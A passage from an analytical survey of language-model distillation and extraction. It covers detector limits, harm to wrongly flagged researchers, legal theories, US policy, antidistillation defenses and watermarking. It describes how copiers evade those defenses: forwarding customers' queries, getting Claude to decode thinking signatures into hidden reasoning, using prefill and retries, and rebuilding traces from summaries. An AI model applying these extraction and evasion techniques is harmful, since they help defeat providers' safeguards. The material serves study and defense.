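Ari Karchmer studied whether any detector of this kind could come with a guarantee in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023). He defines an observational defense as one that examines the queries a client sends and decides whether to keep serving that client. A provider wants the defense to be both complete, meaning ordinary clients can use the model freely, and sound, meaning it stops anyone who would otherwise reconstruct the model.

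He proved that for models that can be written as decision trees of moderate size, no efficient observational defense that meets a basic standard of completeness can also be sound. The proof assumes that a problem from cryptography called learning parity with noise is hard. Suppose someone holds a secret string of bits and publishes many random strings. Beside each, they state, with random errors, whether it has an odd or even number of 1s in the positions where the secret also has a 1. Cryptographers believe that no efficient method can recover the secret, or even tell the published data from pure noise.

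A copier can use the same kind of secret to disguise queries. To anyone without the secret, they look like random queries from an ordinary client. The copier, who knows it, can combine the answers to learn what they wanted to know. If $Q$ stands for the disguised queries, $B$ for an ordinary client's queries and $D$ for any efficient detector, then for some negligible $\epsilon$:

$$\big|\Pr[D(Q)=\text{alarm}] - \Pr[D(B)=\text{alarm}]\big| \le \epsilon$$

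So a detector that flags 1% of ordinary clients will catch this copier with probability at most $0.01 + \epsilon$. The provider can catch more such copiers only by blocking more ordinary clients.

The theorem does not directly cover language models, and nobody has demonstrated such an attack on one. It also covers only the queries themselves, not payment cards, internet addresses, identity documents or limits on how many queries anyone may send.

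Real copiers have disguised their copying by much simpler means than cryptography. When Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded their customers' requests to Claude, the queries looked ordinary because ordinary customers had written them. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought some transcripts from third-party vendors that had logged other people's conversations with Claude, so it obtained those transcripts without sending any queries that a detector could have examined.

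### Who gets blocked

Even a detector with a low error rate can block many more researchers than copiers, because there are many more researchers to block. Suppose a provider monitors 100,000 accounts belonging to researchers, evaluators and developers who use its models heavily, and 200 belonging to copiers. The detector catches 90% of the copiers' accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 180 copiers' accounts and 1,000 legitimate ones. If $\pi$ is the share of accounts that belong to copiers, $t$ the share of those that the detector catches and $f$ its false alarm rate, then the probability that a flagged account belongs to a copier is:

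$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

In this example, 15% of the flagged accounts belong to copiers. The false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.02% to raise that share to 90%.

The detector would also wrongly flag some kinds of legitimate users more often than others. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 accounts belong to people who evaluate models, and the detector flags 20% of these accounts because they send long runs of similar prompts. They would produce 400 of the 1,000 false alarms, despite being only 2% of the legitimate accounts.

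Requiring two signals before flagging an account helps if the signals are independent. A second test with the same error rates would cut the number of wrongly flagged accounts from 1,000 to 10 and still catch 162 of the copiers' 200. But repeated prompts, a shared payment card and a shared network are all normal in a university laboratory, so a legitimate user who fails one test is more likely to fail another. If half the legitimate users who fail the first test also fail the second, 500 of their accounts remain flagged, about three times the number of copiers' accounts caught.

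A wrongly blocked researcher also loses more than a blocked copier. The copier has other accounts and can buy more, but the researcher may have only one and may have to abandon a half-finished study.

How often this happens is unknown. Anthropic's two reports on these campaigns don't give a false alarm rate or the number of accounts restored on appeal, and there is no well-documented case of a provider mistaking a safety researcher's audit for distillation and blocking the researcher. Providers do sometimes, for other reasons, ban people who test their products. In January 2024 the film artist Reid Southen reported that Midjourney, an image-generation service, had banned him while he was documenting its near-copies of film stills.

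Anthropic said in February that it had strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, because these were the routes most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. This is a reasonable response to fraud, but it also burdens small outside groups that might want to study a model. In Senate testimony, Toner (2026) described the general problem as a trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to use.

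The joint advisory comes closest to an exemption. The agencies advise providers to alter their responses subtly when they suspect distillation, without telling the account holder. SecureWorld reports that the agencies want providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes. To do that, a provider would have to know which accounts belong to researchers, and the researchers most at risk are those it has mistaken for copiers. The Next Web observes that every false positive is an ordinary customer who gets worse answers and can't find out.

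Secretly altering the answers an evaluator receives can be worse for the evaluator than a ban, because they may unknowingly publish measurements of a model that other customers never use. Evaluators can reduce this risk by registering a study with the provider in advance, though this tells the provider what to expect. If the provider's terms allow it, they can also repeat part of the study from an ordinary account to check whether the answers differ.

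### Whether copying is theft

Sokhansanj argues that "theft" is the wrong word for distillation under American law. A distiller never obtains the provider's code, and the provider can't own copyright in text without enough human authorship. "Patent infringement" doesn't fit either, because training on a model's outputs doesn't by itself copy a patented implementation.

Trade secret law protects information that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret, but any account holder can see a model's ordinary answers. The nearest precedent is *Compulife Software Inc. v. Newman*, in which a federal appeals court allowed a trade secret claim over the mass collection of online insurance quotes. Unlike distillation cases, that case involved a proprietary database and allegations of copied code.

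Distillers often break the terms of service they agreed to. But Sokhansanj notes that if every breach of a website's terms counted as theft, the concept of theft would have no limit.

He finds a better fit in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, using permitted access for a forbidden purpose generally doesn't violate that law, but getting around a barrier may. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld convictions of people who had entered others' credentials on a public website to extract protected records. A copier who returns under a false name after a ban is in a similar position.

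Anthropic's September report weakens part of this argument. Sokhansanj wrote in July that the trade secret case would be different if distillers could obtain full nonpublic reasoning, but that there was no evidence of this. Anthropic has since described such a case. Claude returns a thinking signature, a coded reference to its raw reasoning that the API uses to look up the reasoning in later calls. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these signatures, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full text. If that account is right, they obtained something Anthropic had taken steps to hide and ordinary customers could not see. A court might well treat that differently from a collection of normal answers.

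Anthropic also says that the networks behind these campaigns used stolen payment cards and API keys. Taking these is theft whether or not distillation is legal, though the thief may be the proxy service rather than the laboratory that buys access from it.

People who want stronger rules mostly cite national security. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats distillation as one way China tries to overcome its shortage of computing power. Anthropic similarly argues that distillation undermines export controls on advanced chips. Neither argument depends on whether a copier has stolen property, so both could justify restricting access more tightly without creating new rights over a model's outputs.

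Sokhansanj accepts that serious safety risks would justify stronger measures, but he wants the government's CAISI to measure how much distillation contributes first. He cites DeepSeek, which had built one of China's strongest models with only 150,000 recorded exchanges. Anthropic later counted 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks, which makes that example much less persuasive. His main point, that nobody has measured the effect on leading models, still holds.

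AI companies' own conduct complicates their accusations of theft. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's complaint alongside its $1.5 billion settlement with authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. *The distillation panic*, an essay in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, supports action against laboratories that break into APIs but warns that the phrase "distillation attack" will give a bad name to a technique that academics and businesses depend on.

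Auditors' legal risk depends on which legal theory applies. Suppose an auditor pays for one account under their own name and trains a surrogate on the answers to find out how the model treats different groups. If the offense is fraudulent access, the auditor has done nothing wrong, except perhaps break the terms of service, but if the outputs are the provider's property, the training set is stolen property. Rules against false identities and ban evasion would cover most of the conduct Anthropic describes without affecting this auditor. An auditor who opens several accounts under invented identities to compare how a service treats them would still be at risk.

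### US policy since April 2026

The White House set out its position on April 23, 2026, in a memorandum by Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, the memorandum calls for the government and companies to share more information and work together on defenses, and marks the start of a new round of technology controls. Kratsios also described legitimate distillation as a "vital part" of producing open models, as Sokhansanj notes, so the memorandum does not oppose the technique in general. SecureWorld regards the September advisory as the memorandum's technical companion.

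The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in April, would go further by authorizing sanctions. The bill had not become law when Sokhansanj wrote in July, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027. Sokhansanj doubts that sanctions would do much to stop distillation. China's Ministry of Commerce has threatened countermeasures if the United States uses distillation as a reason to act against Chinese companies.

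Information sharing has wider support, since no single provider can see all of a campaign that spreads its requests over several. But competitors who cooperate also take on legal risk. Sokhansanj suggests guidance based on an existing antitrust exemption for sharing cybersecurity information, which at the time was due to expire on September 30, 2026. SecureWorld points out that the agencies did not specify who would organize the exchange or what legal protection companies would have. Any such system would also need a way to pass on corrections, because otherwise a researcher flagged by mistake at one provider could lose access to several models at once.

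## Altering or withholding output so that it trains a copy poorly

Detectors miss some copiers and flag some researchers, so providers also try to make the output less useful for training a copy, either by withholding part of it or by changing the text. Withholding log-probabilities hampers auditors as well as copiers, and withholding LIME's bin edges barely protects small classifiers. A language model's written reasoning is the part of its output most worth protecting. In published tests, most changes to that reasoning either fail against a copier who takes simple countermeasures or leave ordinary users much worse off.

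### Antidistillation sampling

A model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposed shifting that choice towards tokens that would make a student trained on them perform worse.

The provider doesn't know which student a copier will train, so it uses a proxy student, a small open model that stands in for the real one. Let $\theta$ be the proxy's weights and $\ell(\theta)$ its loss on a set of problems that the provider wants to protect. If the proxy took one small training step on a candidate token $v$, its loss would change in proportion to:

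$$\Delta(v) = \nabla \ell(\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta \log p_P(v)$$

Here $p_P(v)$ is the proxy's probability for $v$, given the text so far. A positive $\Delta(v)$ means that learning this token would make the proxy worse at the problems. If $p_T(v)$ is the teacher's probability, the provider samples from:

$$\tilde p(v) \propto \exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\log p_T(v) + \lambda\,\Delta(v)\Big)$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how random the choice is, and $\lambda$ controls the strength of the defense. At $\lambda = 0$ the teacher generates text as usual.

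Suppose the teacher gives one token a probability of 80% and another 20%, with $\Delta$ of −1 and +1 and a temperature of 1. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the probabilities become about 60% and 40%. At $\lambda = 1$, they become 35% and 65%, so the token that was less likely is now the more likely one. Starting from 99% and 1%, $\lambda = 1$ would only change the probabilities to 93% and 7%. The method therefore has the most effect where the teacher does not strongly favor one token.

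Calculating a gradient for every token in the vocabulary would be far too slow. But $\Delta(v)$ is also the rate at which $\log p_P(v)$ changes as the proxy's weights move in the direction $\nabla\ell$, which makes the proxy worse. So Savani and colleagues make one slightly damaged copy of the proxy in advance, run both versions at each step, and compare their probabilities:

$$\Delta(v) \approx \frac{\log p_{\theta+\epsilon\nabla\ell}(v) - \log p_{\theta}(v)}{\epsilon}$$

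They tested the method with a distilled Qwen 7B model as the teacher, Qwen2.5-3B as the proxy and Llama-3.2-3B as the student. The student's accuracy fell below its level before distillation while the teacher still answered 70% of questions correctly. Raising the temperature did the same damage only once the teacher's accuracy had dropped to 20%. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy losses of roughly 40% for the student and 20% for the teacher on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. That favors the provider, but few customers would choose a model that had lost 20% of its accuracy.

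### Cheaper ways to alter the text

*DOGe* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) retrained only the teacher's last layer. The training pushes the reasoning tokens away from what proxy students would predict, while ordinary training keeps the final answer correct. The provider doesn't have to run a proxy for each token, and the defense stays in place if the owner releases the weights.

One teacher altered with the DOGe defense gained 1.5 percentage points on GSM8K and lost 2.4 on a test of science questions. A small Gemma student lost between 20 and 39 points across four tests. Those losses are hard to interpret because the paper describes the comparison student in one place as a student of the unaltered teacher and in another as a model with no distillation. The results are also sensitive to the strength of the defense. At about three times the default strength, the scores of both teacher and student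 fell to almost zero.

Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, change the style of the reasoning, and only for users whom a detector has flagged. They use four styles:

- a terse, informal scratchpad
- a digression about something unrelated
- a false start that reaches a wrong answer and then retracts it
- dense jargon

To produce a style, they record the model's internal numbers while it writes plain and styled answers to the same 200 problems. The average difference gives a direction $\hat v$. While the model answers a flagged user, they add a little of that direction to its internal numbers $x$:

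$$x' = x + \alpha\,\lVert x\rVert\,\hat v$$

The strength $\alpha$ is between 0.03 and 0.1. With Gemma 3 12B as the teacher, the method lowered the accuracy of four students by about 6% to 12% on two mathematics tests, and by much less on multiple-choice questions. Digressions alone lowered one student's arithmetic score by up to 32%.

Ngo and Chattopadhyay also ran all three methods on the same teacher. After they removed broken responses, the effects on students were comparable, but the side effects differed:

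| Method | Responses stuck in a loop | Responses with no final answer | Helpfulness, rated 1 to 5 by another model | Time for 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antidistillation sampling | 10.4% | 19.5% | 3.46 | 719 seconds |
| DOGe | 4.5% | 4.9% | 4.16 | 1,107 seconds |
| Changed style | 0.5% | 1.0% | 4.12 | 236 seconds |

The unaltered model took 200 seconds. DOGe was slow because its responses were almost six times as long. Ngo and Chattopadhyay themselves chose the settings for the rival methods, so the comparison is only rough. They also found that DOGe's responses often started well but degenerated later. At DOGe's strongest usable setting, a student trained on unfiltered responses still reached 91% on GSM8K by learning from the intact beginnings.

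### Simple changes compared

Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, compared nine simpler defenses, with Qwen3-14B as the teacher, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the student and 10,000 training prompts. These are the unprotected baseline and four of the nine:

| Change to the output | Student's mathematics (%) | Student's code (%) | Student's conversation (1 to 10) | Teacher's relative loss in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
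| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 | – |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8.41 | 7.9% |
| Deliberate errors in 30% of responses | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 | 23.5% |
| Cut-off after 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 8.10 | 13.0% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 | 83.9% |

Paraphrasing the output gave no protection, and neither did giving users wrong answers 30% of the time, except for a small effect on conversation. Only removing the reasoning seriously weakened the copy, and only in mathematics. The copy's coding was unaffected, probably because a working program already shows how to solve the problem.

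Removing the reasoning also cut the teacher's own mathematics score from 78.4% to 12.6%. Deleting the working from a finished response should leave the answer unchanged, so the procedure may have lost or garbled many answers. If it did, the student trained on broken data, and the test is weaker evidence about hidden reasoning than it seems. The student also ended up worse at mathematics than before training, so a copier who checked would discard those responses. Jiang's main results omit the student's starting scores, so it is hard to tell how much ability there was to protect.

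### Which copier a test assumes

Most of these tests assume a copier who sends each prompt once and trains on whatever comes back. Libon and colleagues argue that a claim about a defense means little unless it specifies three things about the copier:

- The query budget, $Q$, is the number of calls the copier can make to the teacher.
- The data budget, $D$, is the number of different prompts the copier has.
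- The interface profile, $P$, covers what the API lets the copier send, what the provider does to the response, and what the API returns.

$Q$ and $D$ are separate budgets because writing a good prompt takes much more effort than sending it again. Neither budget includes work done on the copier's own computers, such as cleaning the responses, because the provider can't limit it.

Libon and colleagues then repeated the GSM8K test of antidistillation sampling with the original teacher, proxy and student. They fixed $D$ at 5,231 questions and considered only settings where the teacher kept at least 70% accuracy. In the original test, the strongest of these settings had left the student worse than before distillation. But altered responses often contain long runs of repeated text, and deleting these was enough to raise the student above its starting level at every setting, with no additional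 queries.

A larger query budget helped the copier further. With at least two queries per question, the copier could ask again after a wrong answer, and at the three mildest settings the student recovered almost completely. An honest customer would also ask again. If a defended model were right 70% of the time on each independent attempt, a customer would need $1/0.7$, or about 1.4, attempts on average to get a correct answer. Libon and colleagues propose giving the copier the same allowance, which they call the matched-utility budget. A stronger defense makes honest customers ask more often, so it also increases the number of queries a copier could make without standing out. At the stronger settings, this budget restored nearly all of the student's accuracy.

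Finally, they used prefill, a feature of some APIs that lets users write the first words of the model's response. Supplying a single ordinary word raised the student's accuracy by about five more percentage points, and with larger query budgets the defense had almost no effect at any of the settings. The word made the teacher's next words more predictable, which left the defense less room to change them. DeepSeek's API offers prefill, but Anthropic removed it starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

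The same defense removes 40% of a student's accuracy or almost none, depending on what is assumed about the copier. The stylistic defense has a similar weakness. An older paraphrasing program did not undo the changes, but a capable 14-billion-parameter model did when Ngo and Chattopadhyay asked it to rewrite the responses plainly. After this rewriting, responses from some of the most disruptive styles were better training material than the others because they contained more detail.

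### What reinforcement learning repairs

Laboratories seldom stop training after distillation. Javaheri and colleagues point out that earlier tests of these defenses did stop there, and they measured what happens when reinforcement learning follows. They averaged accuracy over GSM8K and two harder sets, Minerva Math and MATH500:

| Student | Before training | Distillation only | Reinforcement learning only | Distillation, then reinforcement learning |
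|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 24.3 | 35.8 | 40.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 34.5 | 61.1 | 64.6 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.5 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.2 | 19.8 | 24.3 | 30.5 |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 21.5 |

Combining reinforcement learning with distillation worked best for all five students, although it beat reinforcement learning alone by only 0.5 to 1.3 points for the Qwen models. Reinforcement learning also usually beat distillation on larger models, which were too expensive to train both ways. Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.7% with reinforcement learning and 36.6% with distillation. The exception was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which often wrote computer code and made up the code's output. Reinforcement learning made it do this more, while distillation stopped it.

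DeepSeek had found the opposite result when it compared the two methods on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. It used a much stronger teacher and a much harder test, which may explain the difference. Either way, a laboratory that has the resources for both methods has a reason to use both.

Javaheri and colleagues then altered a teacher's traces with antidistillation sampling. They call light, moderate and heavy the settings that cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original value. The Llama test did not include the heavy setting:

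| Traces used for distillation | Qwen 0.5B, distilled | Qwen 0.5B, after reinforcement learning | Llama 3B, distilled | Llama 3B, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 40.3 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Unaltered | 38.0 | 40.6 | 18.5 | 27.9 |
| Lightly altered | 34.9 | 40.8 | 17.1 | 22.3 |
| Moderately altered | 30.7 | 41.3 | 14.0 | 21.4 |
| Heavily altered | 13.1 | 34.3 | – | – |

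After reinforcement learning, the Qwen students trained on lightly and moderately altered traces caught up completely with the one trained on unaltered traces. This is the paper's main evidence that reinforcement learning breaks the defense, but it is limited because the student trained on unaltered traces was itself only 0.3 points ahead of the one trained on none, which left hardly any benefit for the defense to remove. The Minerva Math result is more informative because unaltered traces raised the score there by 2.5 points, and the students trained on lightly and moderately altered traces kept nearly all of that gain.

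In the Llama test, unaltered traces added 3.6 points overall, but the students trained on altered traces finished behind the student that had used none. Javaheri and colleagues acknowledge that the defense can work in some cases, though they suggest that these students had a worse teacher. The copier in this test also did not clean the traces, which Libon and colleagues did. Together, the two papers show that a determined copier can often get around antidistillation sampling, but they do not show that reinforcement learning alone is always enough.

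### Hidden and summarized reasoning

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already use a different defense. Their APIs return the final answer in full but only a summary of the reasoning. Javaheri and colleagues tested whether a copier could use a weak model to rebuild approximate traces from the summaries and answers. They first used an open teacher, Qwen2.5-14B trained with reinforcement learning, so that they could compare rebuilt traces with the real ones. These are the Llama 3.2 3B student's scores after reinforcement learning:

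| Traces used for distillation | GSM8K | Minerva Math | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 17.3 | 14.8 |
| Full | 48.7 | 23.6 | 19.4 |
| Rebuilt from summaries | 36.7 | 22.5 | 21.0 |

On the two harder sets, rebuilt traces worked about as well as full ones. On the easier GSM8K, they hurt the student's performance at first, but after a second round of training it scored 49.0%, compared with 48.4% for the student trained on full traces. After that round, the student trained on full traces scored two to three points higher on the harder sets, so summaries may still leave out something useful for training.

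They repeated the test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. For the first two, they also obtained full traces through a weakness they had reported to the companies, and again found similar results on the harder questions. Traces that the weak model wrote without any summaries gave no benefit, so the useful information came from the summaries. Training directly on the summaries gave no lasting benefit either.

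A rough trace can be enough because distillation only has to get the copy to solve a hard problem occasionally. Reinforcement learning then makes correct solutions common.

This is good evidence that summaries leak useful information, but weak evidence of how much a leading laboratory would gain. The students had at most 3 billion parameters, and all the tests were in mathematics. The Llama student averaged 29.1% with full traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 28.8% with those from GPT-5 mini, no better than the 30.5% it reached with traces from the open 14-billion-parameter model. A student this small could not benefit from a better teacher. After reinforcement learning, Qwen students performed the same whether they had trained on full traces, rebuilt traces or none.

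Summaries can also keep a model from revealing a password that appears in its reasoning, and they make more work for anyone trying to copy the model.

### Help that a provider can't withhold

Javaheri and colleagues argue that no defense applied to single responses can stop distillation without hurting users. For example, a researcher may ask a model to prove a theorem, and a copier may ask for the same proof as training data. If the provider leaves out steps, both have to fill them in. The provider can also lose customers to a rival whose model explains more.

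They make an exception for narrow subjects where the risk justifies withholding answers. For example, Anthropic's safeguards stop Claude Fable 5 from answering cybersecurity queries, which reportedly thwarted a rival's attempt to improve its own model's cybersecurity skills.

For everything else, they propose batch-level defenses, which would judge many related queries together and act before a campaign ends. They don't offer a design, and they recognize that copiers spread their queries over many accounts. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) describes one possible approach, LADS. A model normally makes fresh random choices for every response, so a copier who sends similar prompts from many accounts collects varied solutions. LADS makes the accounts share those random choices. Individual users notice nothing, but the copier presumably collects near-duplicates.

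Such a defense could mislead an auditor who estimates a probability by sending the same prompt repeatedly from several accounts. If the responses share their random choices, a thousand of them might contain little more information than one, and the auditor would conclude that the model is far more consistent than it is.

### What altered output does to an explanation

A copier needs a trace whose reasoning is good enough to learn from, and Javaheri and colleagues note that a rebuilt trace need not match the hidden one. An auditor needs to know how the model actually reached a particular answer, which a plausible reconstruction can't show. When only a summary is available, neither can recover that information, but the copier can often manage without it.

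*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) tries to avoid this loss by rewriting traces without removing their content. One of its targets is "self-talk", a model's comments on its own progress, because these convey little reasoning. The paper uses similarity measures and human judgment to check that the information survives. But a comment such as "wait, that can't be right" may be the only sign of where a model changed course, and a rewritten trace could keep every calculation and lose that sign. Rewriting can also serve as a watermark, but readers could lose the same information.

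The other methods change the text while the model is writing it. The trace accurately records what the model wrote, but the model would have reasoned differently for another user or without the defense. Some changes are obvious. In one of Savani and colleagues' examples, a model asked about a painter's sales repeats the word "fiber", says it can't help with sales calculations, and then gives the correct total. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports similar cases, in which meaningless tokens and mixed languages appear before a correct answer. A provider that tests only the teacher's accuracy would count these outputs as successes.

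Subtler changes are worse for an auditor because they look like evidence about the model. DOGe typically adds expressions of doubt and redundant checks to a model's traces, and someone deciding whether to trust a medical answer could easily mistake these for real uncertainty. The false-start style makes the model state a wrong answer and then retract it, which an auditor might report as a near miss.

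A surrogate has the same problem. If the provider alters the model's answers, a surrogate that is faithful to the auditor's data describes the model and the alteration together. Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 loan applications from men and then 1,000 from women, and the provider starts altering responses halfway through. The surrogate may show a difference between men and women that comes entirely from the alteration. Sending the applications in random order would prevent that error, and repeating a fixed set of prompts at the beginning and end could reveal that the responses had changed. Neither precaution helps if the provider alters every response from the start.

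### Altering everyone's output or only a suspect's

DOGe affects every user, and so does antidistillation sampling when a provider leaves it on. This treats people equally and doesn't need a detector, but any loss of quality affects every customer. In the Llama test, the student's results did not get noticeably worse until the teacher had lost at least 10% of its accuracy, a loss that Javaheri and colleagues consider too large for a commercial product.

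Altering only the responses sent to suspected copiers spares most customers, but it requires a good detector. When Ngo and Chattopadhyay altered half of the responses in a student's training data, the student learned about as well as it did from unaltered responses. The damage became clear only at 75%. A provider could reach that level by recognizing most of a copier's accounts, but recognizing half would achieve almost nothing. Copiers who forward their own customers' requests would be especially hard to recognize.

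Altering output harms legitimate users whom the detector flags by mistake. With the detector in the earlier example, more than five legitimate accounts would receive altered answers for every copier's account. Ngo and Chattopadhyay assume a detector exists and do not measure this harm. One of their examples shows that changing the style of an answer can also make it wrong. When asked what someone earns for 50 minutes at $12 an hour, the model in strong scratchpad style rounded too early and answered $9.96 instead of $10.

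Proponents of secret alteration prefer it to a ban because a ban alerts the copier, who can then open another account. The US agencies' advice to alter suspected copiers' responses also relies on secrecy. If the developer instead openly hid the reasoning or refused a request, a wrongly flagged researcher could at least see what was missing and ask for it.

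## Marking output so that a copy can be recognised

A provider can mark its answers instead of making them harder to learn from, and later test whether another model learned from them. A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. Readers can't see it, but anyone with the secret key can test for it. The mark can't stop anyone from copying, and it only helps once the provider has found a suspect model and can examine it.

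### The green-list test

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) described the scheme that most later work builds on. Before the model picks a token, the provider's software combines the previous token with a secret key to seed a random number generator. The software uses the generator to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list, containing a fraction $\gamma$ of all tokens, and a "red" list containing the rest. It adds a fixed bonus $\delta$ to the logit of every green token, and the model samples as usual. The software redraws the lists for each new token, and anyone with the key can reproduce them from the text alone.

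The bonus has little effect when one word is already far more likely than the others. With $\delta = 2$, a green word tied with a red one at 50% rises to 88%, but a red word that started at 99% only falls to 93%. After "Barack", the model will nearly always write "Obama", even if that word is on the red list.

To test a passage of $T$ tokens, the owner counts the green ones, $G$, and calculates how many standard deviations the count is above what chance would produce:

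$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

With $\gamma = 0.25$, 200 tokens of unmarked text should contain about 50 green ones, with a standard deviation of 6.1. If a passage contains 80, $z$ is about 4.9, and roughly one in two million unmarked passages would score that high by chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set their threshold at $z = 4$, which wrongly flags about 3 unmarked passages in 100,000. In one test with 200-token passages, they detected 98.4% of the marked ones. Most of the passages they missed were highly predictable.

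### Why a copy carries a fainter mark

A student trained on marked text learns to favor green tokens slightly, but only after words that appeared in its training data. The division into green and other tokens is random for each preceding word, so learning which tokens are green after "the" doesn't help the student predict which are green after "river". Any unmarked text in the training data weakens the mark further.

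A long sample can reveal even a weak watermark. Suppose 27% of a student's tokens are green, instead of the 25% expected without a watermark. A sample of 200 tokens would then have 54 green ones instead of 50, and $z$ would be only 0.65. A sample of 10,000 would have 2,700 instead of 2,500, with a standard deviation of about 43, so $z$ would be about 4.6.

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, call a mark "radioactive" if it passes to models trained on the marked text. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 100,000 instructions and answers from another Llama model, and varied the share that carried a green-list mark. The table shows how small a marked share they could detect. The p-value is the probability that a model not trained on marked text would score at least as high.

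| What the owner has | With the student's weights | Through an API |
|---|---|---|
| The marked text the student trained on | 1% (p below $10^{-30}$) | 1% (p below $10^{-10}$) |
| Only other marked text of the same kind | 5% (p below $10^{-5}$) | 10% (p below $10^{-5}$) |

The second row is more realistic, because copiers use many accounts to hide. Access to the weights helps because the owner can run marked text through the student and score its prediction at every token. With only API access, Sander and colleagues had to generate about 1.5 million tokens. The mark barely changed the student's average benchmark score, which was 15.7 when all its training data was marked and 15.8 when none was.

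### Repeated text and false accusations

The formula for $z$ assumes that each token in unmarked text is green with probability $\gamma$, independently of the others. Repetition breaks that assumption. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an article that uses the name 50 times gains 50 green tokens from a single random draw. If every combination in the 10,000-token sample appeared four times, the sample would contain only 2,500 independent draws, and the true standard deviation would be 87 instead of 43. The correct score would then be 2.3 instead of 4.6, and unmarked text scores that high by chance about once in 100 tests.

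Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each combination only once. Testing a student requires a further correction, because the owner prompts it with marked text and any model tends to repeat phrases from its prompt. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) warns that this repetition can look like an inherited mark. When Sander and colleagues used an API to test a model that had never trained on marked text, the average p-value was below $10^{-30}$, which would have looked like proof that it had. After they also excluded combinations that appeared in the prompt, the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected from chance. A provider that accuses a rival on the basis of a $z$ score should therefore publish how it handled repetition.

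### Earlier methods for classifiers

Owners of classifiers had ways to recognize copies before language models became widespread. DAWN, which Sebastian Szyller and colleagues proposed in 2019, deliberately returns the wrong label for a small share of each client's queries, for example fewer than 1 in 200. A copy trained on those answers learns the wrong labels, so the owner can send the same inputs to a suspect model and count how often it returns the same wrong labels.

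Dataset inference, which Pratyush Maini, Mohammad Yaghini and Nicolas Papernot introduced in 2021, leaves the output unchanged. A classifier's boundaries tend to lie farther from the examples it trained on than from new ones, and copies inherit some of this difference. The owner therefore checks whether a suspect model's boundaries also lie farther from the owner's private training data than from new examples. Similar tests are much less reliable for language models. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026) note in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* that most methods for telling whether a text was in a language model's pre-training data do little better than chance.

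### Marks designed for a student to learn

The green-list bonus is the same for every green token, including ones a student would almost never write. Xu and colleagues concentrate it on tokens that a student is likely to pick up. They adapt antidistillation sampling and its proxy student. If $q_t$ is the proxy's probability for token $t$, and $L$ is its total probability for the green list $S$, the change to the token's logit is proportional to:

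$$\Delta_t = q_t\,\big(\mathbb{1}[t \in S] - L\big)$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[t \in S]$ is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one. Suppose the proxy assigns a probability of 50% to one green token, 49% to a red token and 1% to another green token. Then $L$ is 0.51, and the changes are 0.245, −0.250 and 0.005. The increase for the likely green token is 50 times the increase for the unlikely one.

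Xu and colleagues compared the two marks on school arithmetic, at strengths that left the teacher about equally accurate. The student came from a different model family than the proxy, and they could query it only through an API. Their method identified 55% of marked students and the ordinary green list 24%, with no false alarms among 100 unmarked students. But at that strength the teacher answered only about 67% of questions correctly. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) report in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* that the same teacher scores 89% without a mark on a slightly corrected version of the test. Few providers would give up that much accuracy for a test that misses almost half of all copies.

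Ma and colleagues leave the teacher alone and have another model rewrite its finished reasoning traces. To mark a copy, the rewriter hides an arbitrary statement, such as "x137 = 666", in 10% of the traces. The owner later prompts a suspect model with "x137 =" and checks whether it answers "666". These are the detection rates after 5 and 20 queries:

| Student | Hidden statement detected | False alarms | Green list detected |
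|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100%, 100% | 0%, 2% | 0%, 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55%, 99% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 98%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 39%, 88% |

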